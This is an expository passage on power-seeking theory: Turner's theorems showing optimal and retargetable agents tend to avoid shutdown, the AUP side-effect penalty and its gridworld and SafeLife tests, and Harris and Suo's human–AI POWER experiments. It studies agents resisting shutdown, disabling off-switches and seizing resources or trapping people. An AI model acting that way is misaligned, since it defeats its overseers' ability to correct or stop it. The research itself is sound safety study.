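Delays stop mattering if the agent cares only about its average reward per step over an unlimited future, which is the limit as the discount rate approaches 1. A policy then matters only for the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Turner and colleagues call this a recurrent state distribution, and write RSD(s) for the set of those available from s. Settling in a room gives that room a share of 1, however long the journey was, and alternating between two rooms gives each a share of one half.

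Theorem 6.13, the main result, compares two sets of these long-run outcomes, D and D′, both available from the same state s. It has two conditions.

- D contains a copy of D′.
- The outcomes in D and D′ have no states in common with any other long-run outcome that is strictly the best for some reward function.

Then P(D, average) ≥most P(D′, average), where P is now the probability that some policy with the highest average reward ends up in the given set. If D has an outcome outside the copy that is strictly the best for some reward function, the reverse, P(D′, average) ≥most P(D, average), is false.

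The second condition is there because a swap also changes the value of any other outcome that involves the swapped states. Suppose an agent can stay in A, stay in B, or alternate between B and C, but can't stay in C. If rewards of 4, 3 and 1 are assigned to the three states in all six possible ways, staying in A is best three times, staying in B twice, and alternating once. Staying in B is best less often than staying in A because alternating also collects B's reward. When A is worth 1, B 3 and C 4, alternating averages 3.5 and beats staying in B.

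### Shutdown as one place among many

Corollary 6.14 follows from the theorem in a few lines. Suppose that from s the agent can be certain of reaching a state x and staying there, and can do the same with another state y. Let D′ be the single outcome of staying in x, and let D be every other long-run outcome. Swapping x and y turns staying in x into staying in y, which is in D, so D contains a copy of D′. Nothing lies outside the two sets, so the second condition holds automatically. Therefore

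P(everything except staying in x, average) ≥most P(staying in x, average),

and if there is a third state where the agent can stay, the converse is false.

So far, this has nothing to do with survival. By the corollary, robots that can idle anywhere in a room and earn the highest average reward tend not to stay at its centre forever, though they may cross it. The same is true of every other spot. Shutdown differs only in that the agent can't leave. Entering a terminal state means staying in it, so agents that tend not to end up there must also tend not to enter it. In this model, agents tend to avoid the off state for the same reason that they tend not to stay in any one spot forever.

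The conclusion depends on how many long-run outcomes the model contains besides shutdown. The chess robot in the three-state example can end up only in Off or Secured, so the corollary guarantees only a tie. If the robot had a second permanent activity, such as painting with the switch disabled, reward functions would favour staying on by two to one. But if a model had one way of being on and nine distinguishable ways of being off, the same theorem would have most far-sighted agents end up off. Treating shutdown as a single state is a modelling choice, and Turner and colleagues defend it only by observing that task models often represent shutdown with terminal states.

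The 2021 paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze and dies if a ghost catches him. It keeps the rules of movement but discards the score, so the agent could have any reward function over the states of the game, and hardly any of these functions resemble the real score. In the example position, going left means immediate death and a "game over" state that shows the final configuration. Going elsewhere leaves thousands of long-run outcomes within reach, so by the corollary, agents that maximise average reward tend not to go left.

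Because the "game over" state records the final configuration, dying later in another part of the maze is a different outcome from dying now. Some agents avoid the ghost because they prefer a different ending. Pac-Man therefore tends to avoid dying here and now, which is a narrower tendency than staying alive indefinitely.

### A choice between shutdown and a hub

One example illustrates the theory. An agent can either shut down for good or move to a hub that leads to n rooms. It can stay in any room but not in the hub. Each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent cares only about its average reward.

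There are n + 1 long-run outcomes, Off and the n rooms. Their rewards come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and shutdown is best for 1/(n + 1) of goals. A direct calculation gives the same answer. If Off has a reward of x, each room has a lower reward with probability x, and all n rooms do with probability xⁿ. The average of xⁿ over x between 0 and 1 is 1/(n + 1).

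By the earlier formula, the hub has a POWER of n/(n + 1), and Off has 1/2 as before.

| Rooms beyond the hub | Share of goals for which shutdown is best | POWER of the hub | POWER of Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 9/10 | 1/2 |

The shares don't depend on the uniform distribution. Take any four different rewards and distribute them over Off and three rooms. There are 24 arrangements, and the highest reward falls on Off in 6 of them, so staying on wins by 18 to 6. With nine rooms, staying on wins by nine to one in every orbit where the rewards all differ. (The starting state and the hub have rewards too, but including them multiplies both sides of the count by the same number.)

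The theorem guarantees much less than this. Swapping Off with the first room matches the 6 arrangements that favour shutdown with 6 that favour staying on, which shows only that at least as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown. Swapping Off with the second room matches the same 6 with another 6, and swapping it with the third room matches them with the rest. Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with a million such swaps guarantees a stronger tendency than an environment with one, but did not settle the question in 2021. Turner's 2022 dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, reports lower bounds on the strength of the tendency, which come from his work on agents that are not optimal.

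The example also shows how much depends on patience. An agent with discount rate γ reaches Off one step from now but a room only after two, and in between it collects the hub's reward. It shuts down if the reward of Off is higher than (1 − γ) times the hub's reward plus γ times the best room's. The probability of that is

1/2 − γ(n − 1)/(2(n + 1)).

If the agent cares only about the next step, shutdown is best for half of goals whether there are three rooms or nine, so the agent has no tendency to avoid it. At a discount rate of 0.9, shutdown is best for 27.5 per cent of goals with three rooms and 14 per cent with nine. As the discount rate approaches 1, these figures fall to 25 and 10 per cent.

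Suppose there are nine rooms and one of these agents likes the fourth best. It goes through the hub to the fourth room and stays there forever. It would do the same and earn the same reward if the other eight rooms had been bricked up beforehand. Nine tenths of agents avoid shutdown, each to reach a single room. None of them benefits from the number of rooms, although that number makes the hub's POWER high. For each of them, the room is the end, passing through the hub is a means to it, and access to the other eight rooms is a side effect.

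This matters to an operator who wants to predict how the agent will respond to a change. If the operator bricks up the fourth room, the agent will turn to its second choice, which is Off one time in nine. An agent that valued having many rooms to choose from might act to keep all nine open. The population the theorem describes looks much the same from outside as a population of such agents, as long as nobody changes which rooms are available.

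Turner says explicitly that the agents need no bad motive. He discusses an example by Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI, in which a machine that must prove a mathematical conjecture turns the whole planet into computing resources. He writes that this involves no "ill will" or "evil intent". The machine is searching for plans that raise its chance of a proof, and leaving resources to humans lowers that chance.

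### More POWER without being optimal

Optimal agents need not go where POWER is high, even though POWER is the average of what optimal agents can achieve, so their tendency to do so is not true by definition. Appendix B of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* gives a counterexample with the same figures as the choice between college and trade school, which first exposed the problem.

A far-sighted agent whose rewards are drawn independently from a uniform distribution chooses between two actions, N and NE. N leads to more POWER than NE (3/4 versus 2/3) but is optimal for a smaller share of goals (1/3 versus 2/3).

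POWER is an average over goals, so a large gain for a few goals can raise it even if most goals gain nothing. In the careers version, adding the third career raises the average by 1/12. That increase comes entirely from the third of goals for which the new career is best, and their average gain is 1/4. The probability that an action is optimal depends on how many goals it is best for, not on how much better it is for them.

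Turner and colleagues also show that the same gap exists for "most" reward functions. The long-run outcomes available after NE are a strict subset of those available after N, so the outcomes after N contain a copy of those after NE without any renaming of states. By a version of Proposition 6.6 for far-sighted agents, N therefore leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions of goals. If N were also at least as likely as NE to be optimal for most distributions, this would have to hold under independent uniform rewards, because the orbit of that distribution has only one member. But under those rewards, N is optimal with probability 1/3 and NE with probability 2/3.

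Theorem 6.13 is consistent with this because it concerns where agents end up, not which way they go. In the counterexample, both actions lead to some of the same destinations. By contrast, when two actions lead to entirely separate sets of destinations, and one set contains a copy of the other, the action with the larger set tends both to lead to more POWER and to be optimal. The choice between shutting down and staying on is usually like this, since an agent that is off can't reach anything else. Turner and colleagues think such choices are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible, but this is an impression they haven't proved.

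### What the theorems leave open

The theorems concern finite environments in which the agent always knows its current state. Most real tasks are only partially observable; a robot, for example, may not know where its off-switch is or whether somebody is about to press it.

The theorem also assumes that agents are optimal, but learned policies rarely are in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to generalise because researchers are trying to bring learned policies closer to optimal, and Turner later extended the theory to suboptimal agents.

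The main theorem also requires the agent to care only about its average reward. POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER in the limit also does so for agents that are patient enough. The 2021 work has no equivalent result for the probability that an action is optimal when the agent is merely very patient, and Turner and colleagues left that to future research. This gap doesn't matter in the hub example, because the share of goals that favour shutdown moves smoothly towards its limit.

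Irregular randomness can stop the theorem from applying. Suppose that each door from the hub leads to the intended room 98 per cent of the time and to each of the other two rooms 1 per cent. Every long-run outcome beyond the hub is then a mixture of three rooms, while shutdown is still a single state. No swap turns one into the other, so Theorem 6.13 doesn't apply, although the agents would behave almost as before. Turner and colleagues hoped that later work would deal with sets of outcomes that are "almost similar".

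A more serious limitation is that the theorem guarantees its result for only half of each orbit and counts every arrangement equally. In practice, some arrangements are far more likely to arise than others, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to do this, but reply that it may still be hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. That is plausible, but the proofs neither support nor undermine it, and philosophers later objected that counting goals predicts nothing about any one agent.

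Turner put the conclusion more strongly in his dissertation, where he writes that the "vast majority" of objective functions will score plans that avoid shutdown more highly. In the hub example, the share that favours avoiding shutdown is half with one room and nine tenths with nine, so a claim about the vast majority depends on the world offering an agent many more distinct futures when it is on than when it is off. This seems likely for an agent that can act freely in the physical world, but it is a judgement about the world and doesn't follow from the symmetry.

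Turner and colleagues state that their results do not mathematically prove that superintelligent agents would seek power, and they make no claim about when such behaviour might become plausible. Extrapolating from their results, they expect agents with the highest average reward to stop people from deactivating them wherever that is physically possible. They also conjecture that very patient optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around them. The theorems don't establish this, because POWER measures what one agent can do in its environment, and the 2021 work does not formalise when one agent's gain is another's loss.

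## Attainable value and harm to others (2019–2022)

The theorems describe a single agent, but an AI system that gains POWER endangers people only if they lose something as a result. Turner and colleagues acknowledge in the 2021 paper that they cannot yet formally explain "if, when, or why" an agent that seeks POWER will take power away from others. They cite earlier experiments in which an agent that minimised a human player's empowerment behaved like an adversary and agents that maximised it were helpful. But those agents' goal was to reduce or increase the player's options, which most agents in the theorems don't aim to do.

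To support a conclusion about danger, the model must include other people and what they can do. It must also include a reason why the agent's gain would be their loss, such as a shortage of land or electricity, and an estimate of how much they would lose. Gallow and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* both question whether keeping options open leads to disempowerment.

### A robot and a bridge

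A robot can take either of two equally long roads to a yard with three sheds. It can't come back, and it can stay for good in any shed but not in the yard. The hill road harms nobody. The river road crosses a bridge, which collapses behind the robot. While the bridge stands, a person who lives beside it can settle in her own village or in any of eight others across the river. After it collapses, she has to stay in her own village.

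| Road | Places the robot can end up | POWER of the yard | Places the person can end up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill | 3 | 3/4 | 9 |
| River | 3 | 3/4 | 1 |

These figures assume a far-sighted robot and uniform random rewards for the three sheds. Both roads lead to the same POWER, so neither is more POWER-seeking than the other. If the robot's goal concerns only sheds, both roads also serve that goal equally well.

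Adding the bridge and the person to the model doesn't break the tie. Suppose each state also records whether the bridge stands and where the person lives, and she settles in the village she likes best. Each road still leads to three long-run outcomes, one for each shed. Swapping the outcomes with and without the bridge for each shed turns either road's set of outcomes into the other's. Theorem 6.13 therefore applies in both directions. Some goals are better served by keeping the bridge, but each can be rearranged into one better served by losing it.

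If the robot could return from the yard, the hill road would lead to more POWER, because the robot could still wreck the bridge later. The same reasoning applies to the robot and the vase. But this protects the bridge only as long as the robot might want to wreck it later, and with half of the rearranged goals, the robot would still end up in a world without a bridge.

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) includes a related case, in which an AI system misbehaves while running an electrical grid. The system doesn't hack into other computers to plan better or resist people who want to reduce its influence over the grid. Carlsmith sets such cases aside because he thinks most of the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster comes from AI systems that actively try to gain and keep power. Even if he is right, an operator who watches only for such behaviour would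 miss a case like the bridge.

### Penalising changes in what an agent can achieve

Turner worked on side effects before he worked on the theorems. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) starts from the fact that designers often get a reward function wrong. They can correct it after seeing what the agent does, but the correction won't repair a machine the agent has already broken. The agent should therefore leave the correct goal achievable, even though nobody has told it what that goal is.

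Their method is attainable utility preservation (AUP). As well as its task, the agent gets a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each auxiliary goal i, let Qᵢ(s, a) be the most reward the agent could earn if it took action a in state s and then did whatever was best for that goal. Let ∅ be the action of doing nothing. The penalty adds up how far an action moves these values, compared with doing nothing:

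PENALTY(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The agent then maximises a corrected reward:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. SCALE(s) is usually the sum of the values Qᵢ(s, ∅), so multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten doesn't change the penalty.

Suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, whose values are 10 and 6 if it does nothing. Pushing a crate into a corner would reduce them to 9 and 2. The values change by 1 and 4, so the penalty is 5. Divided by 16 and multiplied by a λ of 0.67, the penalty takes about 0.21 off the reward. Picking up a key would instead raise the values to 11 and 10. Those changes are also 1 and 4, so the agent loses the same 0.21.

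Turner and colleagues penalise gains as well as losses because of shutdown. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and it could avoid this by hiding in the factory. Hiding would raise the value it could attain for nearly every auxiliary goal, since it can't pursue any of them once it is off. If the penalty covered only losses, hiding would not be penalised. Penalising gains too gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown, though not to shut itself down.

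AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, which avoids problems with two other comparisons. If the agent compared the present with its starting state, it would be penalized for the movement of a clock's hands, even though it didn't cause it. If it compared the present with a world in which it had never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might collect the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to make the two worlds match.

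That comparison can make the penalty too small when an effect is delayed. In one example, the agent will be shut off permanently unless it disables a switch within two steps, and its only auxiliary goal is to stay on. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it now is only 1. If the comparison were with being off, the penalty would be 1/(1 − γ), or 250 at a discount rate of 0.996. The remedy is to simulate several further steps of inaction after each choice and compare the values at the end.

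### Tests on small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small boards where an agent moves one square at a time. In four of them, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square. Each of the four has a different side effect to avoid, which is wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off-switch, or blocking a pallet on its way to a person. In the fifth, the agent earns the reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting it back. Each side effect takes 2 points off a score that the agent never observes. In the off-switch test, the agent can't reach the goal without disabling the switch, so the best result is to fail the task.

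The default agents had 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every board state a random reward between 0 and 1. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the environment.

| Agent | Tests failed |
|---|---|
| Ordinary learner with no penalty | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability, an earlier method that penalises making states harder to reach | Off-switch, vase |
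| AUP that penalises only losses | Off-switch |
| AUP that compares with the starting state | Off-switch, pallet |
| AUP that compares with never having acted | Vase |
| AUP that learns by trial and error, without a model | Off-switch |
| Full AUP with planning | None |

The agent that penalised only losses passed every test except the off-switch, so AUP needed the penalty on gains to pass that one. Without a model, AUP left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that strength it never completed the task on the other boards. Reaching the goal ends the episode and reduces every auxiliary value to zero, and the resulting penalty of λ outweighs the reward of 1. The full method, which plans with a model, therefore relied on an accurate forecast of the shutdown to pass the off-switch test, and a robot outside a toy world may not have one.

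On the crate board, five random auxiliary goals were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that attainable values for different goals tend to rise and fall together, so an action that ruins one goal usually ruins many. This correlation also helps explain why an average such as POWER can be informative about a single goal. But the board was small, and an agent could damage far more in a larger environment.

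### SafeLife

Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) describes a harder test, a game that puts an agent inside Conway's Game of Life, where cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent can make patterns collapse merely by walking past them. Wainwright and Eckersley wrote that methods such as AUP needed more research before anyone could apply them to environments with so many changing states.

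*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) describes agents that earned rewards for building grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. Green cells earned nothing, so damage to them counted as a side effect. The side-effect score measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Disturbing one pattern typically added about 4 to the score.

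There were billions of states, too many to learn values for goals that assign a random reward to each one, so the researchers used a single auxiliary goal. An agent moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress its observations into one number, which served as the auxiliary reward. The agent spent the next million steps learning the attainable values for this goal and the last 3.9 million learning the task with the penalty. For comparison, the researchers trained another agent on the task alone with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

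| Task | AUP's reward compared with PPO | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's |
|---|---|---|
| Build, few green cells | Higher | 27.8% |
| Build, more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Build, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 111% | 39% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |

These averages come from about four sets of eight randomly generated environments, mostly with five training runs on each set. The researchers tested the agents in the same environments used for training. In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP's side effects were just over half of PPO's, rather than 27.8 per cent, and the paper's appendix suggests that the results depend on which environments the generator produces.

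A cruder penalty, which counted every cell that differed from its initial value, protected green cells better than AUP in two of the four tasks, although its agents usually earned less reward. It failed when yellow cells appeared at random, because the world then changed whatever the agent did. The agent wandered and usually earned no reward. AUP's advantage is that it hardly penalises changes the agent can easily undo, such as moving a crate it can move back.

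Some findings are hard to explain. Using four or eight auxiliary goals gave worse results than using one, the opposite of what had happened on the small grids. Raising λ made the agent more cautious until it stopped moving. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the system runs, with statistical guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. It also replaces attainable values with arbitrary scoring functions.

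### A penalty that ignores motives

The AUP penalty depends on the state, the action and the auxiliary goals, and on nothing else about the agent. If the chess robot cuts the wire to its off-switch, its reason for doing so changes neither the penalty nor the POWER it gains. The designers don't have to work out that reason, whether a machine can want anything, or whether a broken vase was a means or a side effect.

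The robot's goal still affects whether the penalty works. In the three-state example, disabling the switch was worth 7.3 to the chess robot and playing on was worth 3.57, so a single penalty of less than 3.73 wouldn't stop it. For a robot that only needs wire to mend its arm, a much smaller penalty would be enough to make it look for wire elsewhere. An operator can set the penalty without knowing the robot's motive but can't tell from the penalty alone how the robot will respond.

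AUP can also miss harm to other people, because it measures only what the agent can achieve. If the robot's auxiliary goals concern only its own position, the hill road and the river road get the same penalty, however high λ is. The bridge affects the penalty only if some auxiliary goal depends on it. On the small grids, bumping into the person affected the penalty, just as bumping into a crate would, because the random goals assigned rewards to states of the whole board, including those with the person in them.

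Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have distant effects that its auxiliary values don't reflect, and they neither assume nor model the presence of another agent. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so attainable utility preservation (AUP) doesn't penalize an agent for failing to prevent harm. In his dissertation, Turner says he does not have an approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power, and he describes AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact.

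The dissertation also recasts the problem as a game in which a human tells the AI its goal only after the AI has begun to act. The AI does best by keeping a range of plausible goals achievable. The bridge then matters if the human might later ask the robot to do something that requires it. The person's freedom to move still counts only indirectly, as something the AI may later have to provide.

### POWER for two agents

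A more direct approach is to calculate the person's POWER as well as the robot's. In the bridge example, if the robot takes the hill road, the person can settle in any of nine villages and her POWER is 9/10. If it takes the river road, her POWER falls to 1/2, the same as for an agent that is off. The robot's POWER is 3/4 either way.

In 2022 Edouard Harris, who co-founded Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo ran experiments of this kind on gridworlds. *Summary of the sequence* begins with a single agent in a maze. When the agent was very short-sighted, with a discount rate of 0.01, POWER was about equal at every junction. When it was far-sighted, POWER was concentrated in a few squares near the middle of the maze. Harris suggests that far-sighted agents might therefore compete for the same few positions, though he notes that experiments with one agent can't establish this.

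The two-agent version puts a human and an AI on the same board. The human first learns the best policy for each possible goal without the AI there. The experimenters then freeze that policy and let the AI learn its best response to it. This order reflects the assumption that a powerful AI learns so much faster than people that people seem to stand still by comparison. Each agent's POWER is still the usual average over goals, but attainable value is now what the agent's policy earns while the other agent follows its own policy.

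Harris and Suo then varied how closely the two agents' goals matched. When the goals were identical, the two had equal POWER in each of the 81 joint positions on a three-by-three board, and their POWER was highest when both stood in the centre. The human was better off when the AI had more options, because the AI would use them for their shared goal.

When the human and the AI had unrelated goals, the human's POWER was highest when the human stood in the centre and the AI was in a corner. The more options the AI had, the more POWER it had and the less the human had. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other, even though their goals were not opposed. Harris concludes that agents with unrelated goals tend to compete by default, at least in the settings studied, and calls this direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis.

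This depends partly on the definition of goals, which gives a reward to every joint position, so the human cares where the AI stands as well as where the human stands. The agents apparently couldn't block each other on the small board, so a human whose goal concerned only their own square would have lost nothing, whatever the AI did. The experiment therefore shows how indifference turns into conflict when two agents have preferences about the same things, but not how often people and AI systems would be in that position. The assumptions also favour the AI heavily, since the human never adapts to it. That may suit a distant future better than a period in which people can still respond.

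*Instrumental convergence* (Harris and simonsdsuo, 2022; simonsdsuo is Suo's username), the last part of the series, moved to a larger board with a more complicated layout and let the agents interact physically. Harris reported in a reply to a reader that when the agents were far-sighted enough, the AI had more POWER in positions from which it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. Setting the trap would leave it with less POWER than holding back, because it would have to stand at the corridor's entrance and give up most of its own options. An AI with one particular goal might still gain nothing from being able to set the trap.

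In the same exchange, Harris speculated that a machine built to make as many paperclips as possible might first turn the Earth into computers, which would give it high POWER because they help with almost any goal. It would then use them up to make paperclips, and its POWER would fall towards zero as it closed off every other use of the planet. He hadn't tested this, but if he is right, some of the worst damage could come from actions that reduce the machine's POWER.

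## Beyond optimal agents: retargetable decision rules and trained agents (2021–2024)

The 2021 theorem covers only optimal agents. Turner began extending it to other agents the same year, with a blog post about satisficers, which accept any option they consider good enough. He found that satisficers also tend to keep their options open, and concluded that the proofs work for any agent whose choices change in the right way when someone changes its goal, whether or not the agent is optimal.

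*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, NeurIPS 2022) turned this into a theorem about decision rules in general. In the paper, a rule is retargetable if rearranging its parameter can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another.

### Counting rearranged parameters

In the simplest example, Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. If he goes left, the ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can finish the game by eating either a cherry or an apple. A decision rule takes a parameter θ and gives the probability of each outcome. The parameter can be a reward function or anything else that has an orbit of rearranged versions.

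Turner and Tadepalli add a number n to the 2021 definition of "most". They write

p(fruit | θ) ≥ⁿmost p(death | θ)

if, in every orbit, the members that make fruit likelier than death are at least n times as numerous as those that make death likelier than fruit. With n = 1, this is the old definition.

A rule is n-fold retargetable from death to fruit if, for each θ, there are n rearrangements that work on every member of its orbit that favours death. "Work" means three things:

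- Each rearrangement turns the member into one that favours fruit.
- The result is still an allowed parameter.
- Two different rearrangements never produce the same result, even if they start from different members.

By Theorem 3.6, if a rule is n-fold retargetable from death to fruit, then p(fruit | θ) ≥ⁿmost p(death | θ). To prove this, suppose k members of an orbit favour death. Applying one rearrangement to all of them gives k different members that favour fruit, as in the 2021 proof. Applying all n rearrangements gives n groups of k members. By the last condition, these groups don't overlap, so at least nk members favour fruit.

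Without that condition, the proof could count the same member twice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* gives an example in an appendix, an invented rule that favours death under three of the six ways to assign rewards to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. In each of those three, swapping the ghost's reward with the cherry's makes the rule favour fruit instead, and so does swapping it with the apple's. But both swaps lead to the same three assignments, so the rule favours death in three and fruit in three.

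The theorem answers the question about multiple swaps that Turner and colleagues left open in 2021. In the hub example with nine rooms, it guarantees that at least nine times as many arrangements favour staying on as favour shutdown, which matches the direct count.

### Which rules the theorem covers

Suppose the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The table gives the probability that Pac-Man survives under six decision rules. Each column covers two of the six arrangements, because the cherry and the apple can swap values.

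| Decision rule | Death is worth 10 | Death is worth 5 | Death is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the best outcome | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the worst outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Noisy choice that favours better outcomes | 0.007 | 0.993 | over 0.999 |
| Satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Draw two outcomes at random and take the better | 0.44 | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Pick an outcome at random | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

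The noisy rule, known as Boltzmann rationality, gives each outcome a probability proportional to e^(value/temperature), with the temperature set to 1 here. The satisficer picks at random among the outcomes that pass its threshold. It never makes death more likely than survival, but in four of the six arrangements the two are equally likely.

An agent that wants the worst outcome avoids the ghost as often as one that wants the best, because both have two ways to end up with fruit and one way to end up dead. More generally, Turner and Tadepalli prove the result for every rule whose choice probabilities depend only on the expected utilities of the available options. The options' labels don't affect such a rule, so swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry also swaps their probabilities. The result still requires a symmetry in which the larger set of options contains n copies of the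 smaller one.

Turner argued that extreme goals are only part of the danger, and that satisficers, which accept any outcome above a set threshold, may also seek power. If most of the outcomes an agent could bring about require it to gain power first, then most of the plans that meet the threshold may require that too, and an agent that picks among them at random will often pick a plan that involves gaining power. This matters because satisficing looks like an easy way to make an AI system safer, since a system told to make at least 100 paperclips has no obvious reason to turn the planet into paperclips.

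Some of the rules have no goal. In one, the parameter is a whole number from 1 to 6. Pac-Man goes to the ghost if the number is 1 and to the fruit otherwise. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers turns death into survival, so Pac-Man survives for five of the six values. A rule that always picks the ghost is not retargetable, because changing its parameter does nothing.

Turner's more practical example of a procedure the theorem doesn't cover is imitation. A system trained to copy people has no utility function for anyone to rearrange, and it is biased towards what people ordinarily do. He thought a procedure with this kind of bias might be safer than a flexible one that can aim at anything, though flexibility also makes an AI system useful.

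### Learning to leave the first room

Turner and Tadepalli also wanted to reason about learning algorithms, whose outcome probabilities are hard to calculate. They used Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player collects treasure in a temple full of deadly traps. The game is hard for learning algorithms because points are rare.

At the start, the player has five actions: up, down, left, right and jump. Suppose an algorithm tries them repeatedly, learns how much reward each one brings, and settles on the one that seems best. Its choice is fourfold retargetable away from "down", because the reward for "down" can be swapped with the reward for any of the other four. So for most reward functions, it learns to choose a different action.

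Leaving the first room takes longer. A planner could assign a reward to every possible screen and act so that the highest-reward screen is showing after 1,000 steps. Many more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, because the player can visit more places, carry more items and have more scores. If there are 500 times as many screens outside, at least 500 times as many reward functions make the planner leave as make it stay.

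A learning algorithm can't compare all the screens, and it can only learn to reach places that it finds. DQN, a well-known algorithm from 2015, isn't good enough to leave the first room, so no choice of rewards can make it leave. A better algorithm might explore three more rooms and find a sword, when the first room contains only a key. Turner and Tadepalli suppose that the reward depends on which items are on the final screen. They argue that this algorithm would stay in the first room only if a key was worth more than a sword, and that swapping the two rewards would then send it out. (They also list a screen with both items, which is worth more than a key alone if all the rewards are positive, so an algorithm that found it would leave anyway.)

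Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, to be more retargetable still. From this they conjecture that better learning algorithms are generally more retargetable, so agents trained with them will show these tendencies more strongly. The reasoning is partly informal. In 2022, they thought that training an agent to do a task was not yet dangerous, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) could not produce the long sequences of actions needed to resist the designers. They predicted that trained agents would tend to seek power in the real world once the algorithms became capable enough.

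They also list cases in which the results don't apply or give no cause for concern. For example, a robot that maps terrain should avoid being switched off if that is what its owners want. They did not see how to apply the theorem to partially observable environments with infinitely many states.

### Selecting actions or outcomes

Turner and Tadepalli state that retargetability is a property of the process that trains or selects a policy, while power-seeking is a property of the policy itself. The tendency to seek power therefore depends on what the process would have produced with other parameters, not on any one agent's reasons. Suppose a factory trains a thousand robots, each with a different arrangement of the same rewards, and its training process is ninefold retargetable away from shutdown. If the arrangements were sampled fairly, the owner can expect at least 900 of the robots, apart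 from ties, to avoid shutdown, without inspecting any of them.

But she does need to know what the process selects for. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge will die unless he goes down the ladder at once. A rule that rewards his five available actions for their own sake chooses an action other than going down for four out of five reward functions, so he dies. A rule that rewards outcomes usually sends him down the ladder, because most outcomes require him to be alive. The theorem applies to both rules but predicts opposite behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli find retargetability over actions less concerning than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful.

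The theorem doesn't require an agent to prefer one outcome to another, but its worrying applications assume that the agent can steer towards an outcome. Choosing actions for their consequences in this way is a large part of what people mean by acting for a purpose. A rule can pick an outcome at random, without favouring any, but Pac-Man must still make moves that lead to it. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, which is very different from turning the steering wheel at random. If Pac-Man moved at random, a ghost would soon catch him.

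The difference also affects what happens when an operator changes the environment. A maximiser that likes cherries and a mechanism that links the numbers 2 to 6 to the action "go right" look the same until she moves the ghost to the right and the fruit to the left. The maximiser will then turn left, while the mechanism will keep going right and die.

### Turner's doubts about reward

Around the time of this work, Turner changed his mind about what a reward function does. His 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that deep reinforcement learning, which uses rewards to adjust a neural network, will not generally produce agents that value reward for its own sake above everything else. It also argues that during training a reward function strengthens the computations that led to reward, and is not a statement of how good different outcomes are.

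Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, and each press strengthens whatever made the robot recognise the rubbish and pick it up. The robot then works out that it could press the button itself. Its training has not strengthened any desire to press buttons, and pressing it would gradually turn the robot into one that presses buttons instead of clearing rubbish. Turner therefore saw no particular reason to expect the robot to seize the button. He limited the argument mainly to algorithms that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world.

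One objection is that mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms converge on the optimal policy. Turner replied that those proofs require conditions that don't hold in the real world, such as trying everything. If people learned that way, anyone who would find a drug on the other side of the world extremely rewarding would inevitably travel there to take it. A second objection is that training selects agents that get a lot of reward. Turner pointed out that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing creatures that care mainly about it. If an agent is rewarded for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal.

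In 2025 he qualified this. He had not understood in 2022 that language models learn so much from text before reinforcement learning that they might already be thinking about reward when it begins. Training could then strengthen those thoughts. He regarded this as a question for experiments.

This matters for the theorems because the 2021 work represented an agent's goal with a reward function and a highly capable agent with an optimal policy. In May 2023 Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an early post of his about the theorems. He called the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, because it gave a badly unrealistic picture of the role of reward functions in reinforcement learning. He also called the focus on optimal policies misleading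 for thinking about alignment. He thought the 2022 work with Tadepalli made the same mistake to a lesser degree.

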